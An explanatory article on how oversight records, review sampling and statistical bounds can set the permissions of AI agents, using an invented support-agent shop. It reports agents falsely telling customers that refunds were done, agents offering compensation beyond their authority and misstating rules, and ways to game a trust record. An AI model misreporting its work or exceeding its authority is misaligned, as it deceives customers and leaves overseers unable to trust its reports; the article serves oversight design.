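# Should AI agents have less autonomy where their actions have never been checked?

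## What an oversight record is and what a gap in it can mean

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools such as email, databases or a command line. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent works in a loop. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting, and repeating until it finishes the task or needs a person. For example, an employee might give Anthropic's model Claude photos of the receipts from a business trip. Claude would transcribe each photo, extract the vendor and the amount, and submit the expense through the company's system. If the system flagged a hotel charge for exceeding a nightly cap, Claude might ask whether to look up the expense policy before trying again.

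Researchers have no agreed definition of "AI agent". Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare OpenAI's wording, which stresses independent work on a user's behalf, with Anthropic's, which stresses a model's control over its own process and tools. The tools matter most for anyone setting permissions, because through them a mistake in a model's output becomes a payment or a deleted file.

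Authorization is the decision, before an action runs, to allow it, refuse it or send it to a reviewer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) places this decision at the moment of the tool call, when the model proposes a call and the system around the model decides whether it goes through. The paper also separates authorization from authentication, which establishes only who is asking. An agent can hold a valid login to a billing system and still lack permission to issue a particular refund.

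In practice, the system usually allows the action, allows it and logs it so that someone can review it later, holds it until a person approves, or refuses it. The outcome normally varies by action, even for the same agent. For example, a user may let an agent read a calendar freely but insist on approving every invitation it sends. Asking a person is common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined the public documentation of 21 production agent systems and found that 15 ask users to approve actions as they arise.

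In published designs, the choice among these outcomes depends mostly on how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, sorts actions by those two properties. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* takes a similar approach, by default letting agents read freely but requiring them to ask before they write or delete.

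Neither property depends on the agent's history. Deleting a customer's account is just as irreversible whether a supervisor checked the agent's last thousand deletions or nobody has ever checked one. It is an open question whether that difference should also affect the permission, and the answer depends on how much anyone can learn from a missing check.

### The oversight record

An oversight record counts how many actions one agent took in one action category, how many of them someone reviewed, and how many faults the reviewers found. An action category is a group of actions that share one record and one permission, such as refunds up to $100. A fault usually appears in the record as a correction, which means that a reviewer rejected, changed or reversed the action.

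Broad statistics on human oversight cannot replace these counts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public interface. In 73% of them a human appeared to be in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications with a limited view of the customers' wider systems. Even if they are accurate, "in the loop" covers both an accountant who opens every refund and a user who clicks "approve" by reflex. An average over all calls also doesn't show which kinds of action people checked. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, while customer service made up a few percent at most.

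In this invented example, an online shop runs a customer-support agent that works in four action categories, and the shop's log shows the following:

| Action category | Actions taken | Actions reviewed | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft replies to customers | 5,000 | 500 | 6 |
| Refunds up to $100 | 400 | 150 | 0 |
| Account deletions | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Emails to outside suppliers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

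Reviewers examined 150 refunds and found nothing wrong. They examined none of the twelve deletions, and the agent has never written to a supplier. A manager who saw only the last column would miss these differences, which the middle columns show, and would conclude that draft replies are the agent's weak spot and that the other three categories are equally clean. Deletions and supplier emails are both unchecked categories, meaning that no one has reviewed or evaluated any action in them, whether or not the agent has acted there.

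### What a zero can mean

An oversight record with no corrections can describe four situations. The agent may never have attempted the action. It may have acted without anyone reviewing what it did. Reviewers may have checked the work and found it sound. Or the only checks may have taken place in tests before deployment.

Philosophers have a ready tool for telling these apart. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, asks when the failure to find evidence for a claim counts as evidence against it. Let H be the claim and E an observation that would support it. If E is more probable when H is true than when H is false,

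Pr(E | H) > Pr(E | not H),

then looking for E and failing to find it lowers the probability of H. His example is a cabin in the snow. Bears leave tracks, so an owner who looks around the cabin and sees none has some reason to think that no bear came by. An owner who never looks has almost no chance of seeing tracks whether a bear came or not. The two probabilities are then equal, the inequality fails, and not having seen tracks is no evidence at all. Stephens makes the same point about medicines: if nobody has looked for a drug's harmful side effects, the lack of reported ones is not even slight evidence of safety.

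Suppose that reviewers picked the support agent's 150 refunds at random and would notice every fault. If the agent got 5% of refunds wrong, the probability that all 150 reviews would come back clean would be 0.95 to the power of 150, or about 1 in 2,200, so the clean reviews are strong evidence against an error rate that high. No one reviewed the twelve account deletions, so the record was certain to show no corrections for them, whether the agent botched all twelve or none. The lack of corrections therefore shouldn't change a person's estimate of how often the agent gets deletions wrong.

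The record contains even less evidence about supplier emails, because the agent never sent any. It may have lacked the tool, or no customer's problem may have called for it, and either reason would be a fact about the shop rather than the agent. An agent that drafts acceptable replies to customers might also write acceptable emails to suppliers, but that inference from one category to another needs its own defence, which the empty row does not provide.

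Nobody complained about the twelve deletions, which is some evidence against the kinds of fault that would surface without a reviewer. A customer whose account was deleted against their wishes would probably write in, but one who asked for a deletion and received a confirmation may never find out that the account still exists.

That second kind of fault is common in tests. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which agents from eight model families handled refunds, flight changes and account modifications. A program compared the database at the end of each conversation with the state it should have been in. The agents failed 1,730 times. In 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail ones, the agent told the customer that the job was done when the database showed otherwise, for example by announcing a refund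 that never existed. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the percentages may not hold for current agents. But whatever the rate, someone who sees only the agent's message can't tell a falsely reported refund from a real one.

In the telecom part of the same test, where the simulated customer could independently verify what the agent had done, the share was only 3%. Advani cautions that it would take more environments of this kind to establish that the verification caused the drop, but the pattern fits Stephens's condition. People's silence is very weak evidence that nothing went wrong unless they were in a position to notice a fault.

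An agent can also miss its own faults. When a tool rejects a bad request, the agent gets an error message and can try something else. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that when the tool accepts a request that breaks the operator's rules, the agent gets no corrective signal and the transcript may look like a success. An unreviewed log full of completed actions could therefore come from a good agent or from one that has been breaking a rule from the start.

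If the shop kept adequate logs, a supervisor could still check all twelve unreviewed deletions. The agent has never emailed suppliers, so to learn how it would do so, the shop would have to test it or let it try.

### How much a clean review is worth

Refunds are the only category in the example where zero corrections provides much evidence about the agent, and the strength of that evidence depends first on the number of reviews. *Missing data as data* illustrates this with burglary, arguing that one can be more confident it is rare in a city if 99% of the population reports none than if 10% does, although neither result rules it out. The shop's reviewers have looked at 150 of the 400 refunds, or 37.5%, and nobody has opened the other 250.

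How much a clean record shows also depends on the catch rate, the share of faulty actions that a reviewer or test notices. If the shop's reviewers notice only half of the faulty refunds, an agent with a 5% fault rate would get 150 clean reviews about once in 45 tries. With perfect reviewers, that would happen about once in 2,200 tries. Stephens has a similar case, in which the cabin owner is staying with a friend who covers up any bear tracks he finds. Clean snow then gives the owner no evidence about bears, however carefully he searches.

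A reviewer who reads only the agent's closing message is in much the same position. Advani asked five AI models to judge whether the simulated agents had completed their tasks, using five prompts and, in a further condition, the full task specification. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of real successes from false ones, no combination scored above 0.65. The judges tended to treat confident language at the end of a conversation as proof that the work was done. So "150 reviewed" is much stronger evidence if the reviewers opened the payment system and confirmed each amount than if they, or a model working for them, only read the transcript.

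This makes the six corrections to the draft replies look better. They give a fault rate of 1.2% among the 500 reviewed drafts, which is not alarming, and they prove that the reviewers notice at least some faults. The refund record doesn't prove this about its reviewers. Its clean result could come from a careful agent or from careless reviewers, and we cannot tell which from the three counts alone.

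### Tests before deployment

None of the four categories was tested before launch, but many real agents are. If the shop had run its agent through simulated supplier emails before going live, the row in the table would still show three zeros. But the category would no longer be unchecked, because someone would have evaluated the agent on that kind of action.

Such tests can be better than live review in one respect. In Advani's data, a program checked every conversation against the database, so a smooth closing message could not make a failed task pass. The agents failed about 22% of the airline and retail tasks and 11% of the telecom ones. A shop could reasonably learn something about these kinds of task from such figures.

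A test checks only what its designers thought to check, in a setting they built. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) looked at conversations in which an agent reached the correct end state but broke the rules on the way, which it calls "corrupt success". A test that scores only the final database would pass these conversations. A judge model flagged 32 airline conversations with GPT-5 that had earned full marks, and closer analysis confirmed 30 as corrupt successes. In some, the agent offered compensation it had no authority to offer; in others, it misstated the cancellation rules to the customer.

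Anthropic draws a related distinction between measuring what a model can do in an idealized setting, with no human interaction or real consequences, and measuring what happens in use. The shop's customers may be angrier or vaguer than simulated ones, and its refund rules will differ from the benchmark's. A passed test is real evidence about the agent, but applying it to live work assumes that the work resembles the test. It makes sense to enter test results separately in the record, so that nobody mistakes 200 simulated emails for 200 real ones.

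### The decision in each category

The shop still has to decide what the agent may do alone in each of its four categories, and impact and the oversight record do not always support the same choice. Draft replies are the only category with known faults, but a bad draft does no harm until someone sends it. Refunds move money, but the agent has 150 clean reviews there. Account deletions are hard to undo and none of the twelve so far has been reviewed, so both considerations favour asking a person, although someone could review those deletions in an afternoon. An email to a supplier may be trivial or may commit the shop to an order, and the agent has never sent either kind.

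## Sorting actions into categories and recording what was checked

Someone chose the four categories in the shop's oversight record. If that person had put everything under "customer service", the record would show 5,412 actions, 650 reviews and six corrections, and the twelve unreviewed deletions would be hidden in a category that looks well reviewed.

### Where to draw the lines

Sorting actions by tool is rarely enough, though it is easiest because the log already records the tool used in every call. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, gives the example of an agent with permission to read email, which may use the same tool to summarize meeting notes or to extract password-reset links. Besides the data, the amount, the recipient and the environment can matter just as much. A deletion in a test database does no harm, but the same command in the live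 one may erase a customer's account. Actions taken with a single tool can also differ in whether they can be undone. The shop can cancel store credit, but it can't easily recover a bank transfer.

*Earned Autonomy* describes the system Schachter built to decide when the agents in his AI assistant for small game studios may act alone. An early version kept one trust score per agent, and agents that had done well on routine tasks went on to take new and risky actions in the same domain without asking. He switched to a score for each category of action, and the system also adjusts its estimate of each action's stakes for the amount, the audience and whether the same thing has happened before. This is one developer's experience, not an experiment, but the failure is easy to understand.

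Categories have to be based on something that can be seen before the action runs. "Refunds the shop really owed" would be a useful category, but nobody can tell which refunds belong in it without reviewing them first. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested how well three AI models read hazard statements from the European Chemicals Agency's web pages. They divided the chemicals into those with one hazard statement and those with several, which can't be done for live work because it requires knowing the correct answer. They note that a deployed system would need a stand-in, such as the size of the molecule.

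Now suppose that the shop breaks its 400 refunds down by amount:

| Refund amount | Actions taken | Actions reviewed | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $20 | 320 | 138 | 0 |
| $20 to $50 | 60 | 12 | 0 |
| Over $50, up to $100 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody has checked a refund above $50, though the 150 clean reviews seemed to cover refunds up to $100. If most of the small refunds were $5 credits for late parcels, the agent could get them all right by following one simple rule and still mishandle a $90 refund for a damaged coat.

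Splitting the categories further soon causes the opposite problem. With three amount bands, four reasons for a refund, three payment methods and two types of customer, the shop would have 72 categories. The 24 categories above $50 have no reviews, and the twelve reviews in the middle band can cover at most twelve of its 24, so at least half of all the categories would be unchecked. Many would be unchecked only because no reviewer had happened to open a refund of that exact kind, such as a returning customer's gift-card refund for a late parcel.

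Tunctürk and colleagues aim for groups in which no case is predictably harder than another, and suggest dividing cases by features such as the type of task and the evidence available to the agent. That is a good test for whether cases can share a record. A permission also depends on how much damage a fault would do, so it makes sense to separate refunds by amount even if large ones are no harder for the agent than small ones. Separating them by payment method is probably unnecessary, unless gift cards run through a different system. The shop can redraw the categories later if its log keeps the details of every action, which can't be recovered from a merged total.

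### Borrowing evidence from similar categories

Statisticians can use fine categories without estimating each one's rate from its own data alone. A tutorial for Stan, a statistical modelling program, describes three options. With complete pooling, every category has the same rate, and with no pooling, the rates are unrelated. With partial pooling, each category has its own rate, but the data from all of them inform each estimate, so the estimate for a category with little data depends more on the others.

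The tutorial's data come from 18 baseball players' first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season. Roberto Clemente started best, hitting safely in 40% of his, and Max Alvis started worst, at 16%. Complete pooling gives both men 27%, while partial pooling gives Clemente 32% and Alvis 22%. Over the rest of the season they hit 35% and 20%, so for both players partial pooling came closer than either complete pooling or their own early averages.

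For the shop, a simple version of the calculation is

estimate = (f + κφ) / (n + κ)

where f is the number of faults found in n reviews of the thin category, φ is the average fault rate in similar categories, and κ is the number of reviews that this average counts for. Suppose that 20 of the 500 reviewed draft replies were in Spanish, and that two of the six faults were among them. On its own, the Spanish category has a fault rate of 10%. The rate for all drafts is 1.2%. If κ is 40, the estimate is (2 + 0.48) / 60, or about 4%.

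The answer depends heavily on κ: it is 7% when κ is 10 and 2% when κ is 200. A full model estimates κ from how much the categories differ, but it needs many categories to do this well. The baseball data, with 18 players, only narrowed κ to between about 25 and 225, so a shop with four categories would mostly be guessing.

Supplier emails have had no reviews, so their estimate would equal φ, or 1.2%. That figure comes entirely from the assumption that supplier emails resemble draft replies, so the category is still unchecked even though the figure looks like a measurement.

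The chemicals test shows the same effect with real models. None of the three failed on any chemical with a single hazard statement, in 18 to 20 runs each. On the other chemicals, GPT-5-mini failed in none of 70 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash in 7 of 69 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 30 of 70. Tunctürk and colleagues used partial pooling with many different starting assumptions and got a range of estimates for each model. For the single-statement chemicals, the top of that range was 7.6% for GPT-5-mini, 11.5% for Gemini and 13.7% for Qwen. The models had nearly identical clean records on these chemicals, so the estimates differed because of their results on the others. Using those results seems right if reading one statement takes the same skill as reading several, but unfair to Qwen if it doesn't.

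Pooling evidence across tasks seems to help when tests are expensive and samples are small. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), a model that did this needed only five trials per task to stay close to a reference based on 80. But pooling can also mislead. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on a small sample. HiBayES, a pooling method from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave an estimate slightly further from the true success rate than two simpler methods did. The paper's own method pools only within a domain, so Python results inform the estimate for C++, but coding results don't affect the estimate for law.

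Other designs don't carry an agent's record from one area to another. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a system for choosing which agent to believe when two of them write conflicting facts to a shared memory. An agent with an excellent record in coding starts at a neutral 0.5 the first time it writes about medicine, whatever its overall average. The researchers want to prevent a reputation earned in one area from overruling a specialist in another, and to limit how much trust a compromised agent can build up. They support this design only by argument, since their experiments don't compare it with a version that pools records across areas.

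Ignoring an agent's record on small refunds when deciding whether to trust it with large ones makes sense if someone might game the record, for example by having the agent issue hundreds of flawless $5 refunds before a fraudulent large one. Where nobody has a motive to do that, ignoring the small refunds wastes evidence. A shop can keep a separate count for each category and pool the counts only when it calculates an estimate. Whoever sets the agent's permissions can then see how much of the estimate comes from the category itself.

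### What to write down for each category

The three counts used so far leave out much of what a reader needs to interpret them. A fuller entry for the draft replies might look like this:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Actions taken | 5,000 |
| Actions reviewed | 500, each compared with the order database |
| Selection of reviews | 400 at random, 100 after complaints |
| Faults and severity | 5 minor (tone, wrong name); 1 serious (promised a refund the shop did not owe) |
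| Model version | Exact release, and the version of the shop's instructions |
| Dates | April 1 to June 30 |

Faults should be recorded in more detail than a yes or no. Schachter's system at first recorded every approval as a success, and some agents were allowed to act alone on drafts that people were consistently rewriting before they clicked "approve". The system now measures how much of the text changed. An untouched draft counts as a full success, a draft with up to 15% changed counts as 0.7 of one, and a draft with more than 70% changed counts as half a failure. Schachter calls this the most useful single feature he added. However, it measures how much work the reviewer did, not how much harm the error could have caused. Correcting a refund from $91 to $19 changes only two characters, so severity should be recorded separately.

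The review count should include only distinct cases. Tunctürk and colleagues ran each of their nine chemicals ten times per model, and their main analysis treated every run as separate evidence. When they counted each chemical once, the top of the range for GPT-5-mini's overall failure rate rose from 3.6% to 33.5%. Ten reviews of nearly identical late-parcel credits may provide little more evidence than one.

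The model version matters because a provider can replace a model without changing the name. Schachter's system automatically increases the uncertainty in its assessment of an agent when the agent's underlying model changes, because the agent's record comes from the old model.

The agent should not be able to write the categories or the record of checks itself. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a design for running a company's agents, keeps a trust level for each skill in a file that the agents use, but bars them from editing the trust fields.

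### When the reviewed cases differ from the rest

How a reviewer selected cases can change what all the other entries in the record mean. Suppose another shop's agent issues 400 refunds, of which 300 are simple and 100 involve partial returns. It gets 2% of the simple ones and 20% of the partial returns wrong, so 26 refunds, or 6.5%, are faulty. A reviewer who checks 150 simple cases because they are quick should expect about three faults and would report a rate of 2%. A reviewer who checks every partial return and 50 simple cases should expect about 21 faults and would report 14%. Even if both judged every refund correctly, neither rate would be close to the agent's overall rate of 6.5%.

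*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this difficulty its name. Its main example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases that person. Outcomes are therefore known only for people whom judges considered safe enough to release, and a program that predicts who will appear may do well on that group and badly on everyone else. The paper proposes comparing judges of different leniency, because lenient judges' decisions reveal more outcomes than strict judges' do.

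For agents, an outcome that no one has seen differs from one that never happened. Someone can still look up the outcome of an unreviewed refund, but a refund that a reviewer blocked has no outcome, and the record will show a correction even if the reviewer was wrong and the shop did owe the money. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a company that made very small loans. When a loan officer approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the repayment data showed who was right, but when the officer refused a loan that the AI would have approved, there was no repayment to check. The best one can do is calculate the result twice, first as if all such cases had gone badly and then as if they had all gone well. If a reviewer blocks 8 of 100 proposed refunds and the other 92 prove sound, the agent's fault rate is between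 0 and 8%.

Unlike courts, the shop can choose at random which finished actions to review. A random 150 of the 400 refunds would contain about ten faults on average, which matches the true rate of 6.5%. The sample doesn't favor easy cases, and it resembles the rest even in ways that nobody recorded. However, random selection doesn't help with faults that reviewers overlook.

The shop can still review risky cases more often, as long as it knows each action's chance of review. Suppose it reviews all 100 partial returns and a random 10% of the 300 simple refunds, and finds 20 faults in the first group and one in the second. The raw fault rate is 21 out of 130, or 16%. But each sampled simple refund stands for ten, so the corrected total is 20 + 10 = 30 faults out of 400, or 7.5%. Such estimates are unstable when the sample is small. With no faults among the sampled simple refunds, the corrected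 rate would have been 5%, and with two it would have been 10%. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) describes the same tradeoff in learning from past decisions, where weighting by the chance of observation removes the bias, but the estimates vary widely when that chance is small.

Weighting cannot correct for a group of actions that had no chance of review, because the record contains no reviewed cases from that group. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the standard corrections for a skewed sample often fail when outcomes are recorded only for selected cases, even if the data include everything that influenced the selection. Reserving a share of reviews for randomly chosen actions from the start is therefore much easier than repairing the record afterwards.

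A random sample can still miss rare problems. If five of the 400 refunds went to closed bank accounts and all five failed, a random 10% sample would include none of them about 59% of the time. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) recommends directing some checks at rare situations for this reason. The shop can then use the random reviews to estimate how often the agent fails overall, and the targeted ones to look for faults in situations that a random sample would seldom include.

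### Familiar steps in a new combination

Reviewers can keep a careful record of single actions and still miss a harmful sequence. Suppose a support agent changes email addresses on accounts, sends password-reset links and issues store credit. Reviewers have checked hundreds of each action and found no faults. A stranger then poses as a customer and asks for all three in turn. Each step resembles actions that reviewers have approved many times, but together they give the stranger the account and the money in it.

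Shi and colleagues make this point about permission checks that look only at the next step, since a harmless command to list files can prepare for one that deletes them. They also argue that no program can predict every sequence an arbitrary agent might produce. A person can still read the record of a completed task from start to finish.

Some designs can miss a harmful combination of actions because they judge each action separately. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), a run complies with the rules if and only if every step does. A bad combination fails that test only if someone has foreseen it and written a rule that one of the steps will break, such as a ban on issuing credit within a day of an address change. Schachter's system holds a whole chain of actions for approval if any step needs approval, but it lets through a chain of four trusted steps that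 nobody has ever seen together. *KYA* (2026), a scoring system for agents, does treat one combination as worse than its parts, though someone had to think of that combination first. It multiplies an agent's risk score by 1.25 when the agent has both an administrator's tool and access to financial data.

Multiplying the success rates of the steps doesn't solve the problem either. If failures were independent, five steps that each succeed 99% of the time would all succeed about 95% of the time. But Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that failures aren't independent when an agent's memory and tools carry results from one task to the next. An early error can make every later step wrong. And in the stranger's case no step fails, so the calculation would count the theft as a success.

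Nobody can review every combination of actions, since just ten kinds of action allow 1,000 different sequences of three. But the shop can give each task an identifier that links its actions, and review some randomly chosen whole tasks as well as single calls. It can also treat a few dangerous sequences as separate action categories, each with its own review count. "Store credit within a day of an address change" would then start with no reviews, no matter how many times someone had checked store credits and address changes separately.

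## Estimating a failure rate from a short or empty record

The support agent's 150 reviewed refunds contained no faults, so its observed failure rate is zero, but its true rate may well be higher. An agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong would still show no faults in 150 randomly chosen refunds about 22% of the time. Whoever sets the agent's permissions therefore needs to know how high the true rate could plausibly be.

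### The rule of three

Suppose that the agent gets a share p of its refunds wrong, that faults occur independently of one another, and that reviewers notice every fault. The probability that n randomly chosen reviews all come back clean is then (1 − p)^n. This probability falls as p rises, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which it reaches 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

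p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. For the shop's refunds, it gives 3/150, or 2%.

That means that if the failure rate were above 2%, a record this clean would turn up less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 2%.

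The rule also gives the number of clean reviews a claim requires, which is about 300 for a claim that the agent fails less than 1% of the time. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, uses the same reasoning to plan a few hundred runs for each condition intended to show that agents cause damage less than 1% of the time.

For 30 or fewer reviews it is better to use the exact solution, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). These are the exact bounds for the three refund bands:

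| Refund amount | Clean reviews | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Under $20 | 138 | 2.1% |
| $20 to $50 | 12 | 22% |
| Over $50, up to $100 | 0 | None |

The last row has no bound because (1 − p)^0 equals 1 for any p below 100%, and so never falls to 5%.

### Missed faults and similar cases

If reviewers notice only a share c of faults, each review reveals a fault with probability p × c, and the upper bound becomes

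p ≈ 3/(n × c)

If the reviewer catches 80% of failures, the 150 refund reviews are equivalent to 120 perfect ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 2% to 2.5%. If the reviewer catches half, the bound is 4%. If the reviewer would miss every failure, no number of reviews provides a bound.

Vets use the same calculation to judge whether a region's cattle are free of a disease. In a review of these methods, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) give the probability of finding at least one case as 1 − (1 − p × sensitivity)^n, where sensitivity is the share of infected animals the test detects. They also note that when every test is negative, the results add almost no knowledge about the disease, and none about how often the test misses it.

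The shop could measure its reviewers' catch rate by adding refunds with known faults to the review queue. If reviewers caught 16 of 20, the estimated catch rate would be 0.8, but with so few trials the true rate could be as low as 0.6, which would put the upper bound at 3.3%. In practice, people often assume a catch rate instead of measuring it. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to decide whether an agent is ready for deployment, calculates an exact 95% bound for the cases the agent handles alone. For cases that go to human reviewers, it assumes a success rate without giving a confidence level.

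Reviews of similar cases also count for less than their number suggests. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, describes a standard correction called the design effect:

D = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

where b is the number of cases sampled from each cluster and ρ measures how alike the cases in a cluster are, from 0 for no more alike than any others to 1 for identical. His example is a survey of whether households still use a donated cooking stove. With 75 households per village and a ρ of 0.2, D is 15.8, so visiting a whole village provides about as much information as visiting five unrelated households.

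If the shop's 150 reviews came from 15 delayed deliveries with ten refunds each, the same ρ would give a D of 2.8. The reviews would then count as about 54 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise to nearly 6%. The shop would have to guess ρ or take it from another category, because a record with no faults can't show whether faults cluster.

### A running tally

The rule of three uses only the record, but a manager usually knows more about the agent, such as how well it does on similar work. Bayesian methods combine that knowledge with the record. They start with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each failure rate is before the reviews, and update it to a posterior distribution as results arrive.

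The Beta distribution makes this simple because it can be updated by counting. It has two parameters, a for faults and b for clean reviews, and gives each failure rate p a weight proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). The average failure rate is a/(a + b). Each fault adds one to a and each clean review adds one to b, so after r faults in n reviews, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + r, b + n − r).

The tally can't start at zero faults and zero successes, because the average would then be zero divided by zero. Someone has to choose the starting values, which count as imaginary reviews. In the formula for borrowing evidence from similar categories, the 1.2% fault rate for draft replies had the weight of 40 reviews, so the tally started at 0.48 faults and 39.52 successes.

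The next table compares that start with two others that statisticians often use to assume as little as possible. Beta(1, 1) treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and Beta(0.5, 0.5) gives more weight to rates near 0 or 100%. Each cell gives the average failure rate, then the value that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below.

| Starting tally | No reviews | 12 clean reviews | 150 clean reviews |
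|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50%; 95% | 7.1%; 21% | 0.7%; 2.0% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50%; 99% | 3.8%; 15% | 0.3%; 1.3% |
| Beta(0.48, 39.52), from draft replies | 1.2%; 4.7% | 0.9%; 3.6% | 0.3%; 1.0% |

After 150 reviews with no failures, all three starting assumptions give low figures, though the highest limit is still twice the lowest. With no reviews, every figure comes from the starting assumption. If a dashboard showed a 50% failure rate for unreviewed supplier emails, that number would come entirely from someone's choice of Beta(1, 1).

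Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that supposedly neutral starting assumptions are often the least reasonable. They consider a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old substance caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, and Beta(1, 1) gives nearly the same figure. But Beta(1, 1) assumes a 50% chance that the new substance harms most of the people who receive it, which no radiologist would believe. When Winkler and his co-authors started from the old substance's known risk and assumed a 95% chance that the new risk was less than five times as high, the upper bound fell to 0.11%.

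That starting estimate is only as reliable as the comparison it is based on. New and old contrast agents are given to the same kind of patient for the same purpose, so they are more alike than supplier emails and draft replies.

Winkler and colleagues also warn against using an upper bound as if it were a best estimate. Casey, a newborn, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper bound on the false positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while using the average from a tally based on expert advice gave 5.3%. The figure that looked cautious made her seem less likely to be sick. A shop would make a similar mistake if it compared an agent's upper bound with a human clerk's average. After 150 refunds without an error, an agent's error rate has an upper bound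 of 2% and, starting from Beta(1, 1), an average of 0.7%. The agent would look worse than a clerk who gets 1% wrong if the shop used the upper bound, and better if it used the average.

Schachter keeps a Beta tally of successes and failures for each agent and action category, starting from Beta(1, 1). He points out that tallies of 9 to 1 and 90 to 10 have the same average success rate, 90%, although the first comes from far less experience. His system therefore also calculates an uncertainty score, 2/(n + 2), where n is the number of results so far. The score is 0.20 for the short record, 0.02 for the long one and 1 for an empty one. This lets the system treat an agent that has failed repeatedly differently from one that nobody has tried. However, a rejection adds two to the failure count, while an approval adds at most one to the success count. That may be a sensible way to make the system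 cautious, but it means the average no longer estimates how often the agent fails.

### The Wilson lower bound

Some systems score agents by a lower bound on their success rate, so that a short record scores below a long one with the same average. Jlassi and colleagues use the Wilson bound for high-stakes decisions in their shared-memory system. If s is the share of successes in n outcomes, the bound is

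(s + z²/2n − z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. When every outcome is clean, s is 1 and the formula shrinks to n/(n + z²). For 20 clean outcomes that is 20/23.84, or about 0.84. For 150 it is about 0.975, which corresponds to a failure rate of 2.5%. This is higher than the rule of three's 2% mainly because 1.96 is the value for a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

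At zero observations the formula is undefined, because s is zero divided by zero, so the designer has to choose a starting value. Jlassi and colleagues start their ordinary trust score, the plain share of correct outcomes, at 0.5. If the Wilson bound also started at 0.5, then even if every outcome were correct, it would drop to 0.21 after the first, rise to 0.44 after the third, and pass 0.5 only after the fourth. Starting at 0 avoids this drop, and 0 is also the value that n/(n + z²) approaches as n shrinks to zero. This 0 is a lower bound on the success rate, not an estimate of it, so it does not mean that an untried agent always fails.

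### Rare and severe failures

A few hundred reviews can largely rule out common faults, but rare ones are much harder to exclude. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how much driving this would take for self-driving cars. In 2013, American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3/0.0000000109) without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating a death rate at that level to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Injuries and crashes are much more frequent, so a few million miles could be enough to show acceptable rates for those.

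The same is true of the shop. Suppose that one kind of faulty refund would expose every customer's payment details, and that the owner could tolerate this at most once in 100,000 refunds. She would need about 300,000 clean reviews to be confident that the agent met this limit. If the agent issues 400 refunds every three months, collecting that many reviews would take almost 190 years. The existing 150 reviews barely help, since an agent that made this mistake once in 1,000 refunds, a hundred times the tolerable rate, would have an 86% chance of passing them all. The owner would learn more in an hour by checking whether the refund tool can read payment details.

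Another approach is to divide a rare event into more common steps and test each one. Developers do this when they test whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own servers. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a task with four steps, where the agent has failed all ten tests of each. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the beginning, it can make up to 169 attempts at single steps while its chance of completing the task stays at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the limit is only 10 attempts.

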